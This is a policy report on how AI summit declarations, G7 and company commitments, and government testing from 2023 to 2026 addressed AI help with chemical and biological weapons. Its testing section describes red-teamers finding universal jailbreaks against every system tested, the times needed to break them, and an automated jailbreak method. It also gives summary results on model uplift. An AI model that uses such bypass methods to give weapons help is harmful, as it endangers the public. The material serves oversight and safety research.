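# Chemical and biological weapons risk in the AI summit declarations and company commitments, 2023 to 2026

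## The statements, the weapons treaties and the terms used

Between October 2023 and November 2026, governments and AI companies issued joint statements on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. One recurring risk is that an AI system could help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. The statements are not legally binding, unlike the rules on the weapons themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) ban the weapons outright, and Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004, obliges every state to keep them from terrorists and other private groups. The two questions to ask about each statement are therefore whether its signatories invoked the treaty duties they already had, and whether it led to tests, company decisions, laws or nothing.

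### The statements in order

The statements began with the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and continued through four international AI summits, at Bletchley Park (England), Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The latest came from a separate meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris in November 2026.

| Date | Text | Who issued or signed it | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct | G7 leaders, for organisations that develop advanced AI | Voluntary guidance |
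| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Political declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Political declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Voluntary company commitments |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Political declaration |
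| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris statement (AI Action Summit) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Political declaration |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and international organisations by 24 February | Political declaration |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Global and Indian AI companies | Voluntary company commitments |
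| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 states and 9 companies by 10 November | Political declaration with company pledges |

The Hiroshima code has no list of signatories. The G7 leaders welcomed it in a joint statement, which the US government reprinted in its Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023). The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) gives the publication date and the code's own label, "voluntary guidance".

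Support for the other texts changed from meeting to meeting. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both China and the United States. Six months later, China is not listed in either government text in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and others in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies signed later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. China signed at Paris in February 2025, but the list of countries published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes neither the United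 States nor the United Kingdom. All three countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

*91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that the declaration had 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and the consultancy The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, companies at the summit promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures.

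The November 2026 text is the only one that states and companies signed together. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies and remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch list included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

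### Binding and non-binding texts

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be governed by international law. A government signs the treaty, usually ratifies it through its own constitutional procedure, and must then comply with it, an obligation it owes to the other members. A breach violates international law, and the other members can demand that it stop.

A political declaration is not intended to be legally binding, and its wording usually reflects this. In both weapons conventions, each member "undertakes never" to do certain things. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve to support". No parliament ratifies such a text, and a government that ignores it faces embarrassment or diplomatic pressure but cannot be taken to court. A declaration can cite a treaty, as the Seoul ministers' statement did in May 2024, but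 the citation creates no new duty. Members of the treaty are already bound by it, and signing the declaration does not bind other states to it.

A voluntary commitment is the corporate equivalent, a public promise that no law requires the company to keep. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments let companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish an update with their reasons. Earlier, at Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give that access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (now the AI Security Institute), according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

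Voluntary texts can have some legal effect. A legislature can copy a promise into statute, and a regulator may be able to punish a company that misleads its customers about its safety practices. In both cases, though, the legal force comes from the statute or the consumer law.

### The two conventions and Resolution 1540

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons without any amendment. The convention binds states, and each state must pass criminal laws that extend the ban to people and companies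 under its jurisdiction. As of 2025 it had 193 members. Israel had signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the convention. Its inspectors visit chemical plants that members have declared, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile.

The BWC is the older treaty. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the equipment to deliver them as weapons. Its first article does not expressly ban use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited, but members agreed in 1996 that the convention covers it. It too binds states, which must enforce the ban at home. *With 189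 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) counts 189 member countries and identifies the lack of an independent inspection body as the treaty's main weakness. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members supervise the treaty themselves through review conferences roughly every five years, with a small support unit at the UN in Geneva. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a working group on strengthening the convention that AI could dramatically increase the threat, as the Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

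The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose obligations on all UN members. The resolution therefore binds all 193 of them, including those outside the two conventions. It targets non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting under a state's lawful authority. States may not support such actors in trying to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw those activities and control the relevant materials, including at their borders. A committee of the Council, with a group of experts, reviews national reports and helps states find assistance. The committee has no inspectors, and its current mandate runs to November 2032.

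All three instruments predate capable chatbots, and none of them mentions AI or regulates AI companies directly. Any duties an AI company has under them come through the laws of the country where it operates.

### Why AI entered the discussion

The law prohibits chemical and biological weapons, and making one that works has also required skill. Well-funded groups have failed at it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had university-trained scientists and its own laboratories. It killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its work with biological agents caused no known deaths.

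A general-purpose chat model might be able to work out why a particular person's attempt went wrong, as an experienced colleague can and a search engine cannot. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, the model suggests a cause, and the user asks another question. The fear is that this gives a non-specialist the knowledge or troubleshooting that used to require years of training or a willing expert. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to the ways in which AI "can lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors". The code groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN.

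How much a model's advice would help an attacker is an empirical question. The attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and advice that sounds confident can be wrong. But a model would be dangerous even if it removed only the obstacle that has usually stopped people. Government institutes and companies have been testing for this since 2023, and their results have changed with each generation of models.

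Biological design tools, a second kind of AI, raise a related worry. These specialised models are trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and predict or propose new ones. They cannot discuss laboratory problems with a user, and using them well generally takes expertise. Chat models could therefore increase the number of people able to attempt a weapon, while design tools would mostly extend what trained people can do. However, a general-purpose model that can operate other software could run a design tool for a beginner.

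The statements mainly address general-purpose AI, through the term "frontier AI". The Frontier AI Safety Commitments define it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and apply only to such models. A biological design tool falls outside that definition however capable it is. The Bletchley Declaration also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities, which could include design tools, although it does not name them. The G7 used the term "advanced AI systems" and gave foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and generative AI as examples.

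Both definitions of frontier AI also cover different models over time. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be so far behind it by 2026 that it no longer meets the companies' definition, even though it can give a user the same help as before. Whether that matters depends on what the model could do when it was new.

### Uplift, thresholds and safety frameworks

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other tools. In an invented example, 100 volunteers without scientific training attempt a written planning exercise using web search, and 20 pass. Another 100 use web search and an AI model, and 35 pass. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group had worked without the internet, the measured uplift would include the benefit of information that anyone can look up. The exercise tests only written planning, so it doesn't show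 whether the 35 people who passed could carry out their plans in a laboratory.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In the example, a company might decide before testing that a model crosses the threshold if it raises the pass rate by at least 10 points, which this model does. A company that picks the number after seeing the result can always pick one that its model stays below. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the signatories promised to set thresholds for "severe risks", the Seoul texts' term for the gravest harms a frontier model could enable, and agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached those thresholds. They did not agree on a common number or test, so two companies could run the same exercise, get the same score and reach opposite decisions.

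A safety framework is a company's published policy setting out its thresholds and its plans for a model that reaches them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes a trigger mechanism in which a company has to carry out specific risk assessments and put specific protections in place when a model reaches a high-risk capability level. The example company's framework might require it to block answers on weapons, restrict who can use the model and guard the model's files against theft, then have outside testers try to defeat those protections before release. If the protections fail, the company withholds the model. The Seoul signatories accepted that last step in principle when they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

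## October and November 2023: the G7 code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code, which asked developers to test whether their systems could help someone make or use chemical and biological weapons. Two days later, at Bletchley Park, the same seven governments joined 21 others and the European Union in a declaration on the most advanced AI. The declaration expressed concern about "biotechnology" but did not mention weapons or chemistry.

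### What the G7 asked developers to test

The code lists eleven actions for organisations that build advanced AI. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Developers should have both their own testers and independent outsiders test the system in secure environments, at several stages and especially before release. One recommended method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully.

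The G7 then listed seven kinds of risk for this testing to cover, starting with CBRN. In the text published by the Japanese government, the CBRN entry covers the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons, and specifically mentions non-state actors. Offensive cyber capabilities come second, and the other five risks include models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation.

The G7 code names risks that developers should test for, but it doesn't specify a test, or a score or level of uplift at which they should hold a model back. Developers need only devote attention to the listed risks "as appropriate". A sentence in the preamble states more firmly that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This would presumably cover a model that gave real help to a group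 planning a chemical attack, but the developer decides which risks are substantial.

### The American wording behind the code

Much of the G7's list came from a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Seven leading AI companies made them in July 2023 and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to give "significant attention" to "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the ways AI can lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 entry has the same construction and nearly the same ending. The two entries on cyberattacks are even more alike, and both end by noting that such capabilities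 could also be useful for defence "and might be appropriate to include in a system". The White House had also announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The G7 code added nuclear weapons and non-state actors to the wording of the July commitments, and it reduced "significant attention" to attention "as appropriate". The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded existing models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The code has no such exemption, so it covers a wider range of models.

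Under the July text, companies would publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only as far as was responsible. The G7 asked for "details of the evaluations" without that limit, although a detailed account of a weapons test could help an attacker. The code also states that "organizations commit" to examining these risks, though no organisation had signed it at the time. This wording probably also comes from the American text the code was modelled on.

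President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on the day the code appeared. Unlike the code and the July commitments, the order had legal force. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on whether its model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. The order did not require companies to run such tests, and the interim reporting requirement did not cover chemical weapons.

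Chemical weapons do appear in the order's definition of the models it covered. One criterion was whether a model could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. A model that could do this counted even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

Because nobody could apply that definition without testing, the order set provisional reporting thresholds based on computing power. Developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The second threshold, a thousand times lower, could cover the biological design tools that most definitions of frontier AI leave out. The order also called for a Department of Homeland Security assessment of AI and CBRN threats, a National Academies study of AI and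 biosecurity, and a framework to encourage suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Michael Frank of the think tank CSIS, in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, called the order "sprawling" and picked out biosecurity as one of the few issues on which it was specific.

President Donald Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to collect those test results, on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some similar tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, but that order focuses on cybersecurity and relies on voluntary cooperation. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

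### "Cybersecurity and biotechnology" at Bletchley

The Bletchley signatories wrote that frontier AI could cause substantial harm through intentional misuse or unintended problems of control. They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

A reader who already has engineered pathogens in mind will see them in that sentence, but another reader could take it to mean laboratory accidents, since "such risks" covers both misuse and loss of control. The sentence is harder to read as covering chemical weapons. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both the chemical and biological weapons conventions and could count as biotechnology, but an industrial poison or a synthetic nerve agent could not. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the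 declaration as "at best, a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI".

Two Bloomberg reporters, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), saw a draft of the Bletchley Declaration, dated 16 October, that the UK had circulated to the other governments. They quoted several passages from it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. Comparing these with the UK government's final text shows what the negotiators changed in those passages.

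| Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|
| harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" of these models | harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| narrow AI that "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | narrow AI that "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems |
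| systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages Milligan and Deutsch quoted and nowhere in the final declaration. So somebody did tone the text down. But the reporters also described the draft as raising particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology, the same two fields as in the final version. The UK had apparently chosen those terms before the last two weeks of bargaining, and the bargaining left them alone. (The reporters paraphrased that part of the draft, so a mention of weapons that later disappeared is possible, though they would have had every reason to quote one.)

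### Weapons in the summit's other papers

On the first day of the summit, ministers, company representatives and researchers met in eight roundtables. François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, chaired the one on misuse. The summary of that session, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), is much blunter than the declaration. It states that GPT-4 and its equivalents "make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks", and its examples include designing biological or chemical weapons. Participants expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. They thought governments needed to act to reinforce company safeguards, especially on testing.

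The July commitments had exempted these models. If the roundtable was right, the companies' promise to test for weapons risks began one model generation too late, although the effect was thought to be slight.

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the week before the summit, is more detailed and more cautious. Officials wrote under the heading "Dual Use Science risks" that AI could speed up the life sciences, and that someone could use the same abilities to develop biological or chemical weapons. They wrote that existing models could tailor scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions to the user, had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments", and could make specialised biological design tools easier to use.

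The officials, however, judged the effect of current systems on chemical and biological security "still limited". They said that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained and that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the biological risk. They also said it was unclear whether a model gave a user any uplift beyond web search, because studies "do not yet control for this".

That makes the roundtable's statement hard to assess. "Slightly easier" and "still limited" describe an effect of roughly the same size. But the roundtable summary presents the effect as established, while officials in the same government had just written that the studies could not separate it from the effect of a search engine. The summary contains no supporting evidence. The participants may have known of unpublished company tests, or they may have been giving their opinion. Frank mentioned a RAND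 study, then in progress, that compared what models could tell a user about bioweapons with what ordinary search could find.

The discussion paper is also incautious in its introduction to misuse, which says that frontier AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers. That sentence covers cyberattacks and disinformation as well as weapons, and the paper's evidence is much stronger for the first two.

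No government was committed to any of this. The UK published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit and said they were not a UK policy document. The discussion paper has a similar disclaimer. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries endorsed, was vague about weapons, and the summit's plainest language on them appeared only in papers that nobody had to endorse.

### References to treaties

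Neither the code nor the declaration cites the CWC, the BWC or Resolution 1540.

The G7 code does not cite the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, but this wasn't from any reluctance to mention international rules. The G7 reminded states of their obligations under international human rights law and referred companies to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. All seven G7 states belong to both weapons conventions, so citing them would have raised no legal difficulty. The code's term "non-state actors" is used in Resolution 1540, but it is also common in security writing and appears in Biden's order, so it is weak evidence that the drafters had the resolution in mind.

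The Bletchley signatories promised four times to work through or with "existing international fora" but never named one. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) suggests that the participants were not thinking of the OPCW or the meetings of BWC members, though a generous reading of the phrase could include them. It mentions organisations including the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and several technical standards bodies, but no weapons treaty body.

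A citation would have added no duties, but it would have given the treaty bodies a reason to take up the subject.

### Explanations for the vaguer declaration

Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Rishi Sunak's personal envoy, described the planning in a ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*. He said the UK wanted one layer of agreement that was truly global and another among Western countries. It expected the global layer "to be thin" and had said so publicly from the start. The British government also believed that discussions about governing AI would not be credible without China. Clifford thought that China felt behind in AI at the time, and that even a text as thin as the Bletchley Declaration might not have been possible six months later.

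The UK's timetable for the Bletchley summit also allowed for sessions without China. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among "like-minded countries" (Fortune, 2023).

China may have objected to including the word "weapons" in the declaration, but no such objection is documented. Clifford's account doesn't support that explanation, and one detail in it suggests the opposite. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the visiting British team heard a presentation on AI risk that covered "CBRN and all the same sort of terms" as Western discussions. Several of the Chinese academics at the summit had also signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contained, according to Fortune, which cited the Financial Times. China's foreign ministry may have disagreed with these researchers about what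 to put in an official text.

The number of signatories could matter even if no single country objected, because 28 governments have more sensitivities between them than seven. Israel, for example, signed the declaration but has never joined the BWC or ratified the CWC, so a line about duties under those treaties would have been awkward for it. This too is inference, and it could explain only the missing treaty references, since a country can express alarm about biological weapons without belonging to the convention that bans them. A group of similar size did accept a treaty reference six months later, when ministers from 27 countries met at Seoul, but China was not among them, so both explanations remain possible.

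Disagreement at the summit is a weaker explanation. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the declaration "relatively thin on detail" and described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among the participants about what the problem was. But the dispute was mainly over whether AI might wipe out humanity. Martin, who was sceptical about extinction, still counted easier access to dangerous bioweapons among the coming risks. One would expect negotiators who couldn't agree about extinction to fall back on a risk like bioweapons, on which they were closer to agreement.

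The wording may have a more mundane explanation. Drafters seem to name a field when they describe a general concern and name the weapon when they tell somebody to do something. Biden's order offers some support for this. Its opening statement of policy lists "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers", which is very close to the Bletchley wording, while the later sections, which instruct officials and companies, refer to biological weapons and CBRN by name. A single government wrote both parts and had no other government to satisfy. The Bletchley Declaration could stay general because it gives nobody a specific task, whereas the Hiroshima code sets out what developers should test. This too is inference, but it fits the October draft, which already named the two fields, and it doesn't require an objection that nobody has reported.

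According to the chair's summary, participants at the summit expected the Hiroshima code to become a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI. The G7 governments therefore had little need to press for a second mention of CBRN two days after publishing the first.

### The follow-up each text promised

The G7 leaders gave their ministers instructions in a covering statement, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and made further promises in the code of conduct. The firmer commitments from Bletchley are in the chair's summary, not the declaration.

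| Text | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' statement | Finish a policy framework for the Hiroshima process and write a plan for further work | End of 2023 |
| G7 leaders' statement and Hiroshima code | Review and update the code | "As necessary" |
| Hiroshima code | Propose ways to monitor whether organisations follow the code, in consultation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group | None |
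| Bletchley Declaration | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support an international research network | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Develop national policies based on risk, including tools for safety testing and expertise within government | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Meet again | 2024 |
| Chair's summary by the UK government | Support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | None |
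| Chair's summary by the UK government | Government-led testing of the next generation of models, which some of the countries and the companies agreed to | Before those models' release |

The code's promise of monitoring eventually led to published company reports. Governments came to examine AI's usefulness for chemical and biological weapons mainly through the testing and the scientific report. Both came out of the meetings on 2 November, the day after the countries agreed the declaration. A smaller group of countries joined the testing plan.

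## November 2023 to 2026: government testing and the international scientific report

The Bletchley testing plan required people who could test frontier models, and few governments had them in November 2023. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) that month, and the United States announced a similarly named body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The summit also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report, which has since had an interim version and two full editions. AISI tests models directly, while the report reviews measurements from all sources, including AISI.

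### How an institute tests for weapons risk

The simplest method is an exam. Experts write several hundred chemistry and biology questions and keep them private so that developers cannot train on them. The institute then compares the model's score with the scores of people with PhDs. An exam is quick to repeat on each new model, so it shows trends well. But it measures the model's knowledge using experts' questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

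In a long-form task, the model writes a complete protocol, meaning step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AISI marks each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means at least one essential component is missing. The markers are language models working from a rubric, so AISI has checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. These checks can confirm that the instructions work, but a novice might still be unable to follow them.

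An uplift study tests human users by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without a model and comparing how they do. This comes closest to what governments worry about, but it is slow and expensive, and the models may be out of date before the results appear. The volunteers also perform a harmless procedure instead of a dangerous one, so anyone using the results has to assume that the same skills apply to both.

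Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. AISI's red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, and record how long they take to find one. These tests do not measure whether the model's answers are correct or would help a novice.

### The UK results, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, AISI ran the first chemistry and biology tests that it made public, on models that were already available, according to its *Our fourth progress report*. AISI (2024) identified the five models only by colours and found that several answered more than 600 private questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models these were or whether AISI had the latest versions.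 These tests were not yet the pre-release testing that companies had agreed to at Bletchley.

AISI then shared its results mainly with government and the companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years.

| Test | Baseline | Best models |
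|---|---|---|
| More than 280 open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | Overtook the experts in early 2024; about 60% above them in 2025 |
| More than 280 open-ended chemistry questions | Experts scored 48% | Improving quickly, but less far ahead than in biology |
| Troubleshooting experiments from a written description | Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Overtook the experts in mid-2024; almost 90% above them in 2025 |
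| Troubleshooting from images | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Overtook the experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing laboratory protocols | 5 out of 10 needed for a workable protocol | First workable protocols in late 2024 |

The best model scored about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' 38%, but it still lost roughly 40% of the marks. An expert might notice its mistakes, but a beginner would have more trouble.

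The uplift result is closer to the question governments were asking. AISI had people without a scientific background write protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If, hypothetically, 20 in 100 succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would succeed with the model. The effect is large, but it was measured on a written exercise.

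AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no result for a comparison group, so this is much weaker evidence than the protocol study. The heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more determined. In a DNA design test, models could find the components they needed in online databases but struggled to combine them correctly.

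AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but some systems were much harder to break than others. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and a new technique. Biology was one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found the same model's safeguards much easier to get round on other subjects. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time an expert needs may now be a poor measure of how difficult an attack is.

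Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards. One possible answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI removed text on dual-use biology from language models' training data. The models kept their general abilities but did badly on proxy tests for biological threats, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

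AISI's newest results suggest more caution about biological design tools. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand further training. The same day, it published a second study on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may download the original tools offers less protection.

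### American tests and two changes of name

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, which fulfilled the Bletchley plan's promise for at least these two models. AISI published the evaluations in November and December 2024.

For biology, the American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions on research skills such as interpreting protocols and working with DNA sequences. Other researchers can repeat a public test, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not. Because the questions cover ordinary laboratory research, a high score is only indirect evidence of weapons risk. The two institutes have continued to work together, and their 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, concerned cyber capabilities.

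By then both institutes had new names. On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. At the end of 2025, AISI called this a "clearer, more focused remit".

The Trump administration followed in June 2025 by turning the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. The administration told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

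Dropping the word "safety" came with a retreat from work on bias, but the new mandates were more explicit about chemical and biological weapons than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

### The network of institutes

The Seoul Statement of Intent, signed in May 2024, set out an ambition to link AI safety institutes in an international network. It covers the science of testing and does not single out weapons. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become separate members.

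In December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members. According to AISI, it met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on good practice in evaluation.

None of the network's first three joint testing exercises had chemical or biological weapons as a stated subject. The pilot in 2024 used Meta's Llama 3.1 to compare how institutes measured general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. The second looked at how well safeguards worked across languages. The third, which AISI described in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

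The Seoul statement produced a network that compares testing methods, while the weapons results came from national institutes. Secrecy is a likely reason. A useful weapons test depends on questions and answers that a government would hesitate to share with nine partners, and the network's joint exercises were partly meant to produce methods that anyone could use. Britain and the United States, which already share a great deal of intelligence, worked together to test AI models on biology.

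### Three editions of the scientific report

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the more than 100 experts who contributed to the report had full discretion over its content. Governments do not control the content, though the report has an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. It said that it "remains unclear" how far models helped malicious actors beyond what the internet already offered. It cited two studies of access to information and reported no known study that had measured help with practical laboratory work. Experts disagreed about how useful models were for troubleshooting. They agreed that models able to interpret images and video would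 be more useful, though nobody had tested this.

By January 2025 the experts were more definite about what models could do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that new models could write instructions for making pathogens and toxins that were better than plans written by people with PhDs, though it was still uncertain how much this would help novices in practice. An update that October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), was more cautious. It said models "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but the evidence was "limited and contested".

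The February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes models that match or beat experts on many relevant tests. In one, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice build a weapon. The report still calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". Anthropic had found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that were soon out of date.

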